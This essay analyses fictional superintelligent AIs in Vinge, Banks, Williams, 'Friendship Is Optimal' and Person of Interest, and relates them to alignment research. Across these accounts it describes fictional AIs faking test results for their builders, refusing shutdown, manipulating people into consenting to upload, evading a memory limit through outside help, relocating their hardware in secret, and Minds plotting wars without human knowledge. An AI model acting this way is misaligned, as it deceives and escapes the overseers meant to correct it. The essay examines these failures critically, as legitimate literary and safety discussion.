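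The archive turns out to be easy to use. The researchers follow its recipes, first to build a new network and later to add to it. After about a year, their computers are only a front end to machines they don't understand, and the network has become a Power. It sends them false pictures from every camera and false messages from home until it is ready to spread.

When Pham hears about this, he asks why the researchers didn't stop as soon as their work departed from the records. Blueshell, an alien trader who looks like a potted plant on wheels, explains that such caution is enough in most of the Beyond, where nobody can build a machine much smarter than its builders, but in the Transcend people can. The archives contain countless recipes for using such machines safely, but people can test these only in the Transcend, and a recipe that runs on the device it describes becomes a thinking being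 itself. By the time the researchers can test the recipe, it is clever enough to fake the results.

Once the Blight hurries, it changes more in five or ten seconds than a human civilization does in ten thousand years, which is about 30 billion times as fast. The prisoner in Vinge's essay, who talks his way out of a locked house, thinks only a million times as fast as his jailers.

In that essay, Vinge also considered building rules such as Asimov's Three Laws into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favor the dangerous version. Competition also caused the disaster in an early draft of the novel, in which Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight to avoid losing a war. Vinge dropped this version because the plot around his heroine was weak, and a note beside the prologue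 shows that he worried about seeming to condemn the pursuit of wealth instead. The published version is more alarming because the researchers fail even though no enemy is forcing them to hurry.

### The price of the countermeasure

Two small programs, copied from the minds of a married couple among the researchers, hide in the Blight's network and help the humans plan an escape. At the last moment the Blight discovers that the humans have loaded a data container onto their warship, and it destroys the ship. The Blight's one mistake is that it hardly notices a clumsy freighter full of sleeping children. The freighter carries the Countermeasure, a weapon against the Blight that someone hid in the same archive billions of years ago.

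Over the following months, the Blight takes over whole civilizations, uses their people as puppets, and kills Old One. Pham finally reaches the Countermeasure on a planet at the bottom of the Beyond and sets it off. The Countermeasure can't outthink the Blight any more than Pham can, but it pushes the boundary of the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years, so that the Blight's machines can no longer think. The machines of thousands of innocent civilizations stop thinking too, trillions of people die, and Pham dies as well.

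Kara.Reviews' *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a reader's review, raises the question of whether this was moral or only necessary. The case for necessity is strong, because the Blight leaves its victims nothing worth living for and wouldn't have stopped. But nobody asked the trillions, and most of them never knew there was a choice. In *The Fall of Hyperion*, Meina Gladstone does something similar when she destroys the farcasters, but she is the elected head of the society that suffers the consequences. The Countermeasure also fails to eliminate the Blight. In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), set ten years later, the Blight is still a danger and the rescued children are preparing to face it, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*.

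Vinge's humans are free as long as the Powers find them uninteresting, but they live among old traps, and one careless expedition can end their world. Banks's humans are in almost the opposite position, protected by Minds that largely run their society.

### The Culture

Banks told Strange Horizons that he had been imagining the Culture since at least the 1970s. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes it as a loose federation of seven or eight humanoid species, founded about nine thousand years ago by people living in space. It has no money, because machines make whatever anyone wants. People can change sex and produce drugs in their own glands. Most live for three or four centuries and then choose to die.

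A Mind runs every large ship and every Orbital, an artificial ring with room for billions of people. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Mind of the Orbital Masaq' talks to its inhabitants through any number of bodies at once. It reminds one visitor that it is neither the silver body in front of him nor a program running on a computer. "We are close to gods," it says, "and on the far side." Minds amuse themselves by imagining universes with different physical laws.

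Humans in the Culture decide more than one might expect. Anyone can call a vote on any subject, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. The Culture voted on its war with the Idirans, a religious empire, and people who couldn't accept the result left and formed their own society. Ships and habitats also leave, and sometimes come back. The Culture has almost no laws. If someone behaves badly, others stop inviting them to parties, and if someone commits murder, a small robot follows them for life to make sure they don't do it again.

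In Banks's Culture, some people go rafting on lava after refusing to store the backup copy of their minds that would let them survive an accident. Minds can read anyone's thoughts but consider it disgusting, and in *Excession* (1996) the other Minds shun a ship that does it.

Minds do nearly everything else. They give people the information they need to vote, then carry out the results. Like Asimov's computers, they also design their own successors. Banks acknowledges that the ships don't need their crews, and gives the humans aboard "a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

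He also explains why such beings would bother with people, which Asimov never does. Minds design other Minds within broad limits, and each new Mind is made to want to live and to enjoy understanding things. Banks admits that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but he thinks many would share their makers' aims. In *Look to Windward*, designers have sometimes tried to make a perfect AI, with no trace of its makers' outlook, and it always leaves the physical universe at once. A Mind stays because its makers gave it a taste for their world. The Culture's safety therefore depends on each generation of Minds passing this bias on to the next.

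### What the Minds do in secret

The Culture's Contact section deals with other civilizations, and Special Circumstances, a branch of Contact, does the spying and the dirty work. Both claim to be reducing suffering, and they usually are. Their methods are harder to defend, and they also use them on the Culture's own citizens. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a bored champion named Gurgeh into traveling to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a game. His success helps bring down the empire. He goes home without knowing that the drone that blackmailed him was also his guide on the journey.

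In *Excession*, an object older than the universe appears near a remote star. A few Minds see the chance they have long wanted to deal with the Affront, a cheerful species that has bred its animals and even its own females to suffer. They let the Affront steal a store of old Culture warships, expecting the species to use them to seize the object, which would give the Culture a reason to defeat the Affront. Other Minds discover the plot. The ship that helped with the theft destroys itself in remorse, and another, the *Sleeper Service*, produces an enormous fleet it has secretly built over decades. The war ends almost as soon as it starts, and trillions of human citizens have no say in any of it.

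One human in the novel matters a good deal, but nobody tells him the real reason. Special Circumstances recruits Byr Genar-Hofoen, a diplomat, with a story about an old captain whose stored mind he must collect. In fact the Minds are trading him to the *Sleeper Service*, which has demanded him in return for its help. The ship means well, because it feels responsible for having brought him together with a former lover, who lives aboard and has been pregnant for forty years, and it wants him to make peace with her.

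In *Look to Windward*, Special Circumstances secretly helps reformers to power among the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills about five billion. The Culture admits its part, and the Chelgrians send a widowed soldier, Quilan, to destroy the Mind that runs the Orbital Masaq' and kill as many of its people as died in the war. The Mind has known about him for some time. It fought in the Idiran war, destroyed Orbitals with people still on them, and has never recovered. It arranges for others to keep Masaq' running, and then it and Quilan choose to die together. Afterwards a Culture weapon kills the organizers of the plot in deliberately horrible ways as a warning.

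Banks's Minds can be wrong and know it, and some of them can't live with what they have done. No character in "The Last Question" catches the computer in a mistake of this kind, and no one in *Colossus* gets an apology. The Minds are easier to live beside than Colossus, but their kindness and enormous intelligence didn't prevent five billion deaths.

*The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) gives one reason Minds can't work everything out in advance. They could simulate a society closely enough to predict its future, but the simulated people would be conscious, and switching the simulation off would kill them. The characters call this the Simming Problem. Maddie faces the same problem in *Pantheon* and goes ahead anyway.

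### Subliming

A civilization in Banks's galaxy can also become much closer to a god by Subliming, which means leaving ordinary matter for hidden dimensions where existence is supposed to be endlessly richer. Jacobs (2009) describes the Sublimed as having found a way to "opt out of the physical universe altogether". A whole people usually goes at once. A few individuals come back but can't explain what it was like.

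Vinge's civilizations also climb to the Transcend and vanish from the lives of those below. Clute thinks Banks took a more negative view of this than Vinge did, and *The Hydrogen Sonata* supports him. The Gzilt, who helped plan the Culture but chose not to join, are about to Sublime after ten thousand years. Their holy book's accurate predictions have convinced them that they are special. Then evidence appears that an older species wrote it as an experiment. A Gzilt politician kills thousands of people to hide this, while several Culture ships race to find out whether it is true. They confirm it, discuss what to do, and keep quiet. The Gzilt Sublime on schedule, apart from a few people such as the musician Vyr Cossont, who has helped the ships and decides to stay.

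The Minds could Sublime, and a few do. The Culture as a whole turns down this godhood, mainly because leaving would mean abandoning everyone Contact might still help. Banks admits in his essay that the Culture also needs Contact's work to feel useful, because it has no hunger or danger of its own.

### Freedom or keeping as pets

The objection that the Culture's people are pets appears in the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987). A spy named Horza fights for the Idirans, although he doesn't believe in their god, because he thinks they are at least on the side of living creatures, while the Culture has surrendered to its machines.

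Horza is prejudiced against machines, but his complaint doesn't depend on that prejudice. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a gentle master is still unfree. By this standard the Culture's citizens aren't free, because no vote could make the Minds do something they had all decided against. Citizens can't check the information they vote on either, since it comes from Minds. In *Excession*, only other Minds can discover and stop the conspiracy. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, Jacobs treats the Culture as liberalism taken as far as it can go and suspects that it contains "the seeds of its own critique".

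Banks's own standard is just as awkward for the Minds. *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017) quotes a passage from his essay in which he rejects any system that might treat a thinking creature purely as a resource. He is writing about markets, but the *Sleeper Service* and its colleagues treat Genar-Hofoen in much the same way.

Defenders of the Culture can answer that its citizens, unlike pets, vote on wars and can leave and take their homes with them. In the novels, whole fleets have left. Defenders can also point out that people in every actual society live under powers they can't check for themselves, and that few of those powers have abolished poverty. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011), written for left-wing readers in Scotland, calls the ideas in the books "genuinely revolutionary". Some heads of AI companies now cite the Culture as a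 future worth building.

*Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) begins with a friend's comparison between the Culture and the street dogs of Thailand. The friend says that if dogs of any breed are released there, their descendants all look the same within a couple of generations. By this comparison, civilizations turn into the Culture in the same way. If so, people in very different societies keep ending up with this life when nothing prevents it, which counts in its favor. It doesn't prove that the life is good, because people in the Hyperion novels also gladly accept the cruciform.

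A different worry is that the Minds leave people nothing worth doing. In *Look to Windward*, Ziller, a Chelgrian composer living on Masaq', asks the Mind there whether it could write a symphony as good as his, and learns that it could. When he asks why anyone else should bother, the Mind reminds him that people spend days climbing a mountain only to find others at the top who flew there and are having a picnic. This is a good answer for music and mountaineering, which people can do for the sake of the activity itself. It works less well for medicine or government, where the result matters most, such as whether a patient recovers. Someone who wants to be needed, as well as to enjoy the work, has to join Contact and hope that the Minds are telling the truth about the mission.

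Vinge's essay takes a third position, that the best outcome would be for humans to become the superhuman minds themselves rather than depend on their kindness. Those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". He thought a world of benevolent gods would be wonderful, but said that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. Few people in the Culture seem to want this. Vinge also argued that a mind that never grows can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape than a person. Banks's people avoid this by dying, since they probably couldn't live forever and still have lives on a human scale.

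The critics are right about power. The Minds could do as they liked with everyone aboard, and only their character prevents it. "Pet" describes everyday life less well, because nobody trains these people or decides whom they may love, though Genar-Hofoen is an exception. Whether that freedom is enough depends on how far anyone can trust the Minds to stay as they are. Their record over nine thousand years is good, but the humans would have no way to deal with a change.

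Vinge recalls I. J. Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. At the end of *Excession*, the Minds are in the inferior position. The object that caused the trouble turns out to be part of a channel for beings far above them. After watching how they behave, it reports "a fundamental unreadiness as yet" for contact and leaves. It takes along several ships it has collected, Minds included, and recommends them for study.

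## Makers who tried to bind the god: Prime Intellect, CelestAI and the Machine

The Culture's Minds stay kind because their designers gave them a liking for the human world, and the humans have no rule to fall back on if that liking fades. Other fictional makers build in rules from the start. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a 1994 novel he put online in 2002, a computer scientist builds Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into his machine. In Iceman's fan fiction "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), an AI may upload only people who consent. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), an engineer makes his machine forget everything it knows each night. Unlike the builders of Colossus and AM, these makers saw trouble coming. Their machines mostly obey, and the trouble comes from what the rules leave out.

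Stories about goals taken too literally are much older than computers. King Midas asks Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and then can't eat because his food turns to gold too. Jack Williamson applied the problem to robots in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His humanoids exist to serve people and guard them from harm, so they take away anything that could hurt a person. When their inventor objects, they operate on his brain, which leaves him content.

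### A duty that grows with power

Asimov set out the Three Laws in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

The First Law forbids robots to injure people and requires them to prevent harm. Only the duty to prevent harm grows with a machine's abilities, because a stronger machine can prevent more. Asimov's robots usually had arms and legs and did a particular job, so for most of them the duty went no further than pulling someone out of danger.

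Lawrence, the computer scientist in Williams's novel, builds the Laws in so deeply that a copy without them probably couldn't speak or reason. He also keeps the source code secret so that no army can use his computers to guide missiles. Both precautions work. After a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, Lawrence's newest computer, Prime Intellect, refuses to appear on stage with him again, even on a direct order. Lawrence later realizes that two visitors from the military staged the attack to test the First Law. They learn that the law is real and that Lawrence can't override it, and the company that paid for the computer prepares to shut it down.

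Prime Intellect tries to save itself by looking for a useful discovery. Its chips communicate through a physical effect that their manufacturer only partly understands. Once Lawrence shows it the test data, it works out a new theory of physics in less than a minute and learns to move matter at will. It lifts a briefcase into the air, then sends an angry general back to his colleagues without asking him.

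Lawrence opens the Debugger, a tool for editing the machine's mind, and tries to add three rules. Prime Intellect accepts a ban on moving or altering people without their permission, and another on reading their minds to predict what they will do. It rejects the third, a ban on using technology on anyone's surroundings without permission, because the rule conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do.

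In a hospital less than two kilometers away, a 106-year-old cancer patient named Caroline Hubert is dying of a morphine overdose. Prime Intellect's duty to her drives everything it does next. It squeezes her heart until there is a pulse, removes the morphine, and then removes the tumors. It can't watch over her and study medicine at the same time, so it copies its circuits into some spare silicon. A block one meter long is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. It uses the extra capacity to read a medical encyclopedia and finds that Caroline's underlying problem is old age. Because old age will kill everyone else too, its duty now extends to the whole species.

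Prime Intellect also can't let anyone turn it off. Its duty to protect itself gives way to human orders, but the First Law forbids it to obey an order to shut down because Caroline would die without it. When one of the military men orders a nuclear strike, Prime Intellect explains that it has already replaced every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one.

A little earlier, Lawrence could have tried to stop it by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement, which he thought had a good chance of working. He walked away because he loved what he had made. Six centuries later, he tells Caroline that he would have smashed the machine if he had suspected how powerful it would become, though by Williams's account he did suspect.

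Prime Intellect then rewrites the universe, which the characters call the Change. Instead of keeping track of every particle, it stores only the properties of things that matter to people, which leaves it enough capacity to watch over everyone and restore anyone who dies. It also finds about four hundred worlds with life of their own, and leaves them inactive in its memory. Lawrence explains that the aliens might one day do to humans what Prime Intellect has done to the aliens, and that his definition of "human" doesn't include them. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing five billion people is an expected loss of five human lives, which outweighs four hundred living worlds because Prime Intellect gives those worlds no weight.

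### The cheapest ways to prevent harm

Prime Intellect's universe is far from the worst that the First Law allows. The law can be written as an objective, which is to minimize H, all the harm to human beings that the machine either causes or could have prevented. A machine with unlimited power could have prevented all harm, so H is all the harm that anyone suffers. The table lists some ways of reducing H, roughly from the least work to the most.

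| What the machine does | Harm that remains | Would the author of the law accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redefines "human" so that nobody qualifies | None | No |
| Kills everyone painlessly | One death each, which people would have suffered anyway | No |
| Puts everyone into a dreamless sleep and looks after the bodies | None | No |
| Sets every brain to constant pleasure | None, if harm means suffering | No |
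| Keeps each person in a padded room | None, if harm means injury | No |
| Cures diseases, removes weapons, catches people who fall, and otherwise leaves them alone | Some, forever | Yes |

Killing everyone breaks the ban on injury only if the ban is absolute. A machine that just tries to minimize total harm would favor it, because each person would then suffer a death instead of a lifetime of injuries and a death.

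The only acceptable answer takes the most work and still leaves some harm. Suppose the machine prevents nearly every death but lets people climb mountains and sail small boats, and one person in a million dies doing so each year. Among eight billion people, that is 8,000 deaths a year. The dreamless sleep causes none, so by the First Law it is better by 8,000 lives a year.

To reverse the ranking, the author would have to add freedom to the objective and give it a weight. In this example, a year of waking life for a million people would have to outweigh one death. Most people would agree immediately, since they accept far greater risks whenever they drive, but the First Law gives freedom no weight. Ordering the machine to wake everyone wouldn't help, because the First Law outranks the Second.

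Lawrence's ban on altering people weighs against putting them to sleep or keeping them in constant pleasure, though altering someone is a lesser offense than causing a death. The rule that Prime Intellect rejected would have kept it from locking people up, but also from saving Caroline. Perhaps because it accepted other bans and still has to obey harmless orders, Prime Intellect finds a better answer than most in the table. It lets people do almost anything they like and then undoes the damage.

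### Caroline's argument

Caroline hates the result. On the novel's website, Williams describes a future without war, sickness or fear, "and nothing to do". Young again and unable to stay dead, Caroline becomes a Death Jockey, who arranges her own violent deaths for sport under a contract that keeps Prime Intellect from rescuing her until the last moment. When she learns what happened to the aliens, she goes to confront Lawrence, who lives on an island in a planet-wide ocean to keep visitors away. She builds a boat out of spaceship parts and travels for 186 days.

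Lawrence turns out to be almost powerless. Prime Intellect locked him out of the Debugger while it was healing Caroline, and since then he has been able to look but not to change anything. What he can see includes a number called the Action Potential, which the machine calculates for each thing it might do:

Action Potential = harm if it acts ÷ harm if it does not

Prime Intellect compares the harm it expects from undoing the Change with the harm it expects from leaving things alone, and it has to undo the Change if the ratio falls below 1. The ratio was once 37. It fell to about 12 after Caroline took revenge on AnneMarie, the nurse who had stolen her painkillers. AnneMarie now does nothing but stimulate the pleasure centers of her own brain. When Caroline arrives, the ratio is 4.6.

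Caroline finds a weakness in Prime Intellect's reasoning when she asks what it considers human. It has no fixed test. People have turned themselves into animals or given up bodies altogether, so it has come to think of a human as something that began in a human body and keeps asking it for things. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws require it to do things for humans, and humans are whatever it does things for.

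She then tells the machine directly that she hasn't considered herself human since the Change, because a human being needs something to work for and resist, and the number drops to 3.8. She says that people like AnneMarie are lost to everyone else, that the machine must help anyone who asks to join them, and that, given enough time, everyone will. The number falls to 1.4. She concludes that the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented, and the number settles at 1.12. When Lawrence says he agrees with her, it drops to 1.002. He then asks Prime Intellect to stimulate the pleasure centers of his own brain, and the number falls to 0.999.

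Caroline argues that even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if it is repeated often enough, which is also true of the handovers between Asimov's computers. But nobody in the scene mentions that the risk could fall. People who have held out for a thousand years are probably harder to tempt, and Prime Intellect could limit the practice, as it limited Death Jockey contracts after AnneMarie. Caroline also argues on behalf of everyone alive, and only Lawrence gets to comment.

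Prime Intellect can't undo the Change because it no longer has the resources. The First Law therefore requires something the machine can't do, and the machine breaks down. Something similar happens on a small scale in "Runaround", where a robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. It runs in circles at the distance where its duty to obey balances its duty to protect itself. One of the men frees it by risking his own life, because the First Law overrides both duties. Prime Intellect has no higher law to free it when the First Law conflicts with itself.

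Lawrence and Caroline wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people. They walk to the Ozarks and raise a family. Lawrence dies after 42 years, and Caroline dies 31 years later, after telling the story to her eldest daughter and swearing her to secrecy.

*Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams's essay about the novel, leaves two readings open. The machine may have broken, or the empty Earth may be its new way of keeping people happy, by giving them a life they have to work for. *So what happend to the Transmigration?* discusses a planned sequel, which starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up back in Cyberspace, the machine's artificial world. If so, Caroline never escaped, and she has taught Prime Intellect not to rely on what people think they need. That would make it harder to control, because it had seldom ignored what people said they wanted. Williams ends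 the essay with the last words of AC.

### CelestAI and the meaning of yes

According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling, Iceman's story begins when the toy company Hasbro hires a studio to make an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. The studio's head, Hanna, one of the world's leading AI experts, turns the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, into an AI called CelestAI. She gives it a single drive, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI also promises that everything will be consensual.

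"Satisfy people's values" is a much better goal than preventing harm. A machine that put everyone to sleep would fail at it, because most people value being awake. The rest of CelestAI's goal, "through friendship and ponies", makes sense for a children's game but not for a god. CelestAI can satisfy people best in a simulated world it fully controls, so it wants them to upload, and those who do have to live as ponies. A painter can still paint, but has to do it with hooves. The loss is small for each person, but it is permanent and affects everyone who uploads, because of a phrase in a product brief.

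CelestAI never has to break the consent rule, because it is very good at getting people to say yes. Players spend hours with it, and it learns what each of them wants. According to TV Tropes, it understands psychology, thinks far faster than any human and has enough influence in the outside world to arrange events until almost anyone would agree to upload. It does this to a reluctant man named Lars. Each departure also helps it persuade others, because the world is left with fewer friends, workers and customers. As civilization slowly falls apart, the simulated Equestria looks better every year to those who stay behind.

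The rule is also lopsided, because CelestAI can keep asking after a no, but a yes is final. If someone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying yes on any given day, and CelestAI asked every day for ten years, the chance of that person still refusing at the end would be 0.999^3,650, or about 2.6 percent. CelestAI also raises the odds by changing the person's circumstances. In *Always Say No*, a sequel by another fan, Defoloce, civilization has all but collapsed, and CelestAI recruits a former soldier named Greg to reach those who are now willing to upload, according to TV Tropes' summary.

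Courts can set aside a contract if one side used its influence over the other unfairly, so they look at how someone obtained a signature as well as the signature itself. CelestAI's rule covers only whether a person says yes. A stricter rule could forbid it to make life outside worse or to ask twice, but CelestAI would then have to judge which of its actions count as pressure. Nearly all of them would, because it can predict how people will respond.

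Many readers find the offer attractive anyway. TV Tropes notes that some readers had to be told the story is cosmic horror and not wish fulfillment. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for a science-fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, calls humanity absurdly lucky to get this superintelligence, because other groups in the story are also trying to build one. Most people survive as minds they would recognize as their own, and they are happy. The writer still wants tighter rules on consent.

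This verdict holds only for humans. CelestAI needs matter and energy to run Equestria, and it takes them from everything its definition of "human" leaves out. It takes the Earth apart, including the animals and forests, and then moves on to other planets, some of them inhabited. CelestAI has nothing against the aliens and destroys them only to use their atoms, whereas Prime Intellect at least shuts aliens down out of fear.

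### Finch's forgetful machine

In *Person of Interest*, Jonathan Nolan's CBS series, Harold Finch restricts his machine's abilities more than its goals. He builds the Machine for the American government after the September 11 attacks. It reads all electronic communications and watches every surveillance camera to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government calls irrelevant, so Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to prevent them.

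Finch is careful because he has destroyed dozens of earlier versions, some of which lied to him or tried to kill him. He seals the finished Machine so that nobody can search it or direct it at a target. For each case, it gives out only a Social Security number, which may belong to the victim or the killer. It isn't supposed to talk to people, and it erases its memory every midnight so that it can't grow into a person with plans of its own.

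The Machine gets around the memory limit without breaking it. It sets up a company, prints out its memories before midnight, and has the employees type them back in the next day. Finch's rule covers only what is on the Machine's own drives, and he hadn't anticipated paper copies. The Machine also secretly has its hardware moved to a place unknown to both Finch and the government. By the third season, it remembers everything and speaks to a person of its choice.

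That person is a hacker and contract killer who calls herself Root. She first appears as an enemy who kidnaps Finch to find the Machine and set it free. She worships it, calls it "she", and follows its instructions without knowing the reasons for them. After an interrogator destroys the hearing in one of her ears, an implant in that ear lets the Machine talk to her. Unlike the believers who worship Colossus in Jones's sequel, Root becomes less violent through her worship. She used to think of people as bad code, but under the Machine's influence she starts to protect them.

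Root and Finch argue for years about whether to remove the Machine's remaining limits. Root thinks Finch has crippled a living mind, which will lose to any rival that lacks them. Finch thinks no one should have that much power, however kind they seem, and he remembers the early versions of the Machine that tried to kill him. Their underlying disagreement is about where the Machine's kindness comes from. If it comes from the limits, removing them would be reckless, but if Finch taught the Machine to care about people, the limits only get in its way.

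The series gives some support to both Finch and Root. The Machine goes on protecting strangers after it recovers its memory, as Root would expect. But it also sends Finch's team to a congressman whose death would keep a rival AI, Samaritan, from going online, and they realize that it wants them to kill him. Finch refuses. The congressman lives, Samaritan starts up, and many people die as a result, including some of Finch's friends. Root can argue from those deaths that the Machine was right, though Finch can still object that it had begun to trade lives.

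Samaritan is the Machine's rival. Arthur Claypool, an old classmate of Finch's, developed it for the National Security Agency, and Congress canceled it when the Machine was ready first. It attracts the government because it has none of Finch's restrictions and its operators can aim it at anyone they like. Vinge's fear that competition would favor the machine with fewer rules comes true. The operators soon lose control of Samaritan, and John Greer, the former British spy whose company runs it, asks it for orders.

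Samaritan keeps order by removing people who might disturb it. At the end of the fourth season, the official who supposedly oversees Samaritan, known only as Control, discovers what looks like a plot to bomb the Supreme Court. When she tries to stop it, she finds that Samaritan invented the plot to test who would turn against it, and Greer's men take her away. Earlier that season, the two AIs talk through human representatives, Root for the Machine and a small boy for Samaritan. Samaritan thinks people need firm guidance, while the Machine thinks they should be free to choose, even badly.

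The season's last episode is called "YHWH", the Hebrew name of God. The Machine has spread itself through the electrical grid, and Samaritan is trying to kill it by cutting off the power. Finch and Root save its core by compressing it onto memory chips in a briefcase. The Machine now depends on Finch, the man who had limited it, and as its view of the world shrinks, it sends him a message thanking him for creating it.

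Finch finally stops both AIs by stealing and releasing a computer virus that also destroys much of the world's computer network. By then Root is dead, and the Machine speaks in her voice. Reese gives his life to make sure the virus works. Unlike Lawrence, Finch goes through with shutting down a machine he loves, and he can do so because it doesn't resist. The Machine then restores itself from a copy on a satellite and resumes its work.

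Of Finch's limits, the one on directing the Machine lasted longest, and nobody ever turned it into a weapon against people of their choosing. The limit on its memory failed because a clever enough system can get outside help. In the end, people were safe from the Machine because of its attitude to them and to Finch, which he had taught it but could never check.

### What researchers would recognize

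The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the central problem in 1960, when he warned that if people start a machine they can't easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later explained that small omissions matter so much because a system that optimizes only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values. In the table above, freedom goes to zero in nearly every row because H doesn't include it.

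Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early plan for building a safe AI, names several failures of this kind. One is "subgoal stomp", in which a step toward a goal replaces the goal. Another is "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of succeeding. AnneMarie does this to her own brain, and Caroline expects everyone else to do the same.

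The stories also illustrate researchers' view that power is useful for almost any goal. Prime Intellect doesn't want to rule, and expands because a patient is dying. CelestAI takes over planets to run a game about friendship. Neither needs to value survival for its own sake to have a reason to stay on, because a machine that is switched off can't save patients or please players. Williams considers the Three Laws inadequate for a machine with the powers of a god, partly because they put no lasting purpose above the wishes of the moment. He thinks Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that kept him from fixing its flaws.

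On other points, the stories make the problem look easier than it is. Lawrence speaks a sentence to the Debugger, and the machine adopts it as a law. Real developers can't do this. They train AI systems on examples and feedback, and a system may end up with a goal nobody chose, like the agent that kept going to the spot where the coin used to be. Williams sees part of the difficulty. The words Lawrence uses get their meaning only from their links to other ideas in the machine's memory, and those meanings aren't always the ones he intends.

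Finch's method is closer to real practice. He teaches each version, watches how it behaves and destroys the bad ones. But this removes only the bad versions he catches. A version that hid its intentions well would pass as easily as an honest one, so after dozens of attempts he could not tell which kind he had kept.

Prime Intellect's rise is also far too sudden to be realistic. It learns to control matter in an afternoon, using a fictional physical effect. Williams doubts that a real AI would find anything so powerful, and expects it to make mistakes whose consequences grow with its power. Real systems depend on chip factories, power plants and the people who run them. That dependence gives people more time to notice a problem, but also more reasons to ignore it.

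A machine can understand what its maker meant and still pursue its literal goal, though stories about such machines can make them seem stupid. Today's language models can explain quite well why Asimov wouldn't have wanted everyone asleep. CelestAI must understand people better still, or it couldn't persuade them, but knowing what Hanna would have wanted gives it no reason to do it.

Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and therefore let people correct them. Prime Intellect partly fits this design. It is unsure what "human" means, so Caroline can persuade it to change its mind. But it is certain that preventing harm comes first, and it considers Lawrence's corrections a possible source of harm. Lawrence once tricked it into showing him the Action Potential for letting him read its rewritten code. The number was 1.065, so it did not let him read it.

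## What the stories share and how scholars explain them

The table lists the main stories in order of first publication. The third column gives the limits on each machine, which may be rules, needs or laws of nature.

| Story | How the machine gains power | What binds it | Could anyone have stopped it? | What happens to people | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" (1954) | Engineers link every computer in the universe | An off switch, until lightning fuses it | Only before the link | One man dies while trillions watch | Fear |
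| "The Last Question" (1956) | People give it one task after another, and each computer designs the next | Nothing that Asimov names | Probably in 2061, but nobody wants to | Their minds merge with it | Hope |
| "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) | The government gives it every file and most decisions | It must report truthfully | A boy almost disables it for a month | They depend on a machine that wants to die | Both |
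| *Colossus* (1966) | Washington gives it the missiles, and it joins its Soviet counterpart | Its order to prevent war | Only before the switch-on, though rebels in a sequel succeed with Martian help | Peace under threat of death | Mostly fear |
| *Star Trek*'s Landru and Vaal (1967) | A leader builds Landru to keep the peace; Vaal's origin is a mystery | Landru's duty to its people; Vaal's need for food | Yes, a visiting starship captain does | Calm obedience, then freedom | Mostly fear |
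| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Three war computers become one | It can't leave Earth or create life | Only while its makers were still digging | Almost everyone dies, and one man suffers on | Fear |
| "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975) | It looks after the survivors of a catastrophe | Its wish for people to be happy | Yes, one man breaks it | Freedom that they may not want | Both |
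| Culture novels (1987–2012) | Minds design better Minds and take over the work | A taste for the human world | Only other Minds | Long, comfortable lives | Mostly hope |
| Hyperion novels (1989–1997) | AIs secretly run on human brains | Their need for those brains, and a rival god | Yes, by giving up what they offer | Exploitation, then escape for many | Both |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | Researchers follow recipes from an ancient archive | The Zones, where its machines can't think | Only by leaving the archive alone | Slavery for some, death for trillions | Mostly fear |
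| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994) | It learns to control matter | The Three Laws | Yes, by cutting its power on the first day | Nobody can die, until two people wake on an empty Earth | Both |
| *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) | The government gives it all surveillance data | Sealed code and a nightly loss of memory | Yes, its maker releases a virus | One AI protects them while another rules them | Both |
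| "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012) | It persuades people to upload | Consent, friendship and ponies | Probably only before its release | Happiness as ponies | Both |
| *Pantheon* (2022–2023) | One upload grows for more than 100,000 years | Only her own feelings | Nobody tries | Copies of them relive the past | Both |

In nearly every story, people give the machine its first power, usually for a good reason, such as preventing a war or healing the sick. Even the Blight needs researchers to follow its recipes, and only Vaal has no known builder.

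People could usually have stopped the machine early on, but seldom later. Those who do stop a powerful machine usually exploit something it needs or cares about rather than overpowering it. Bakst uses Multivac's concern for human happiness and Kirk uses Landru's sense of duty, while the TechnoCore falls because it needs human brains. *Person of Interest* is a partial exception, because the Machine lets Finch release his virus but Samaritan fights back. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, even a weapon that moves the Zones only delays the Blight.

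Machines that take over quickly also tend to be frightening, as in "Answer", *Colossus*, Ellison's story and Vinge's novel. Asimov's AC and Banks's Minds take thousands of years or more and are mostly kind. A slow rise gives people time to agree to each step. Prime Intellect is the clearest exception, since it learns to control matter in an afternoon and then treats people fairly well.

### Dread and attraction

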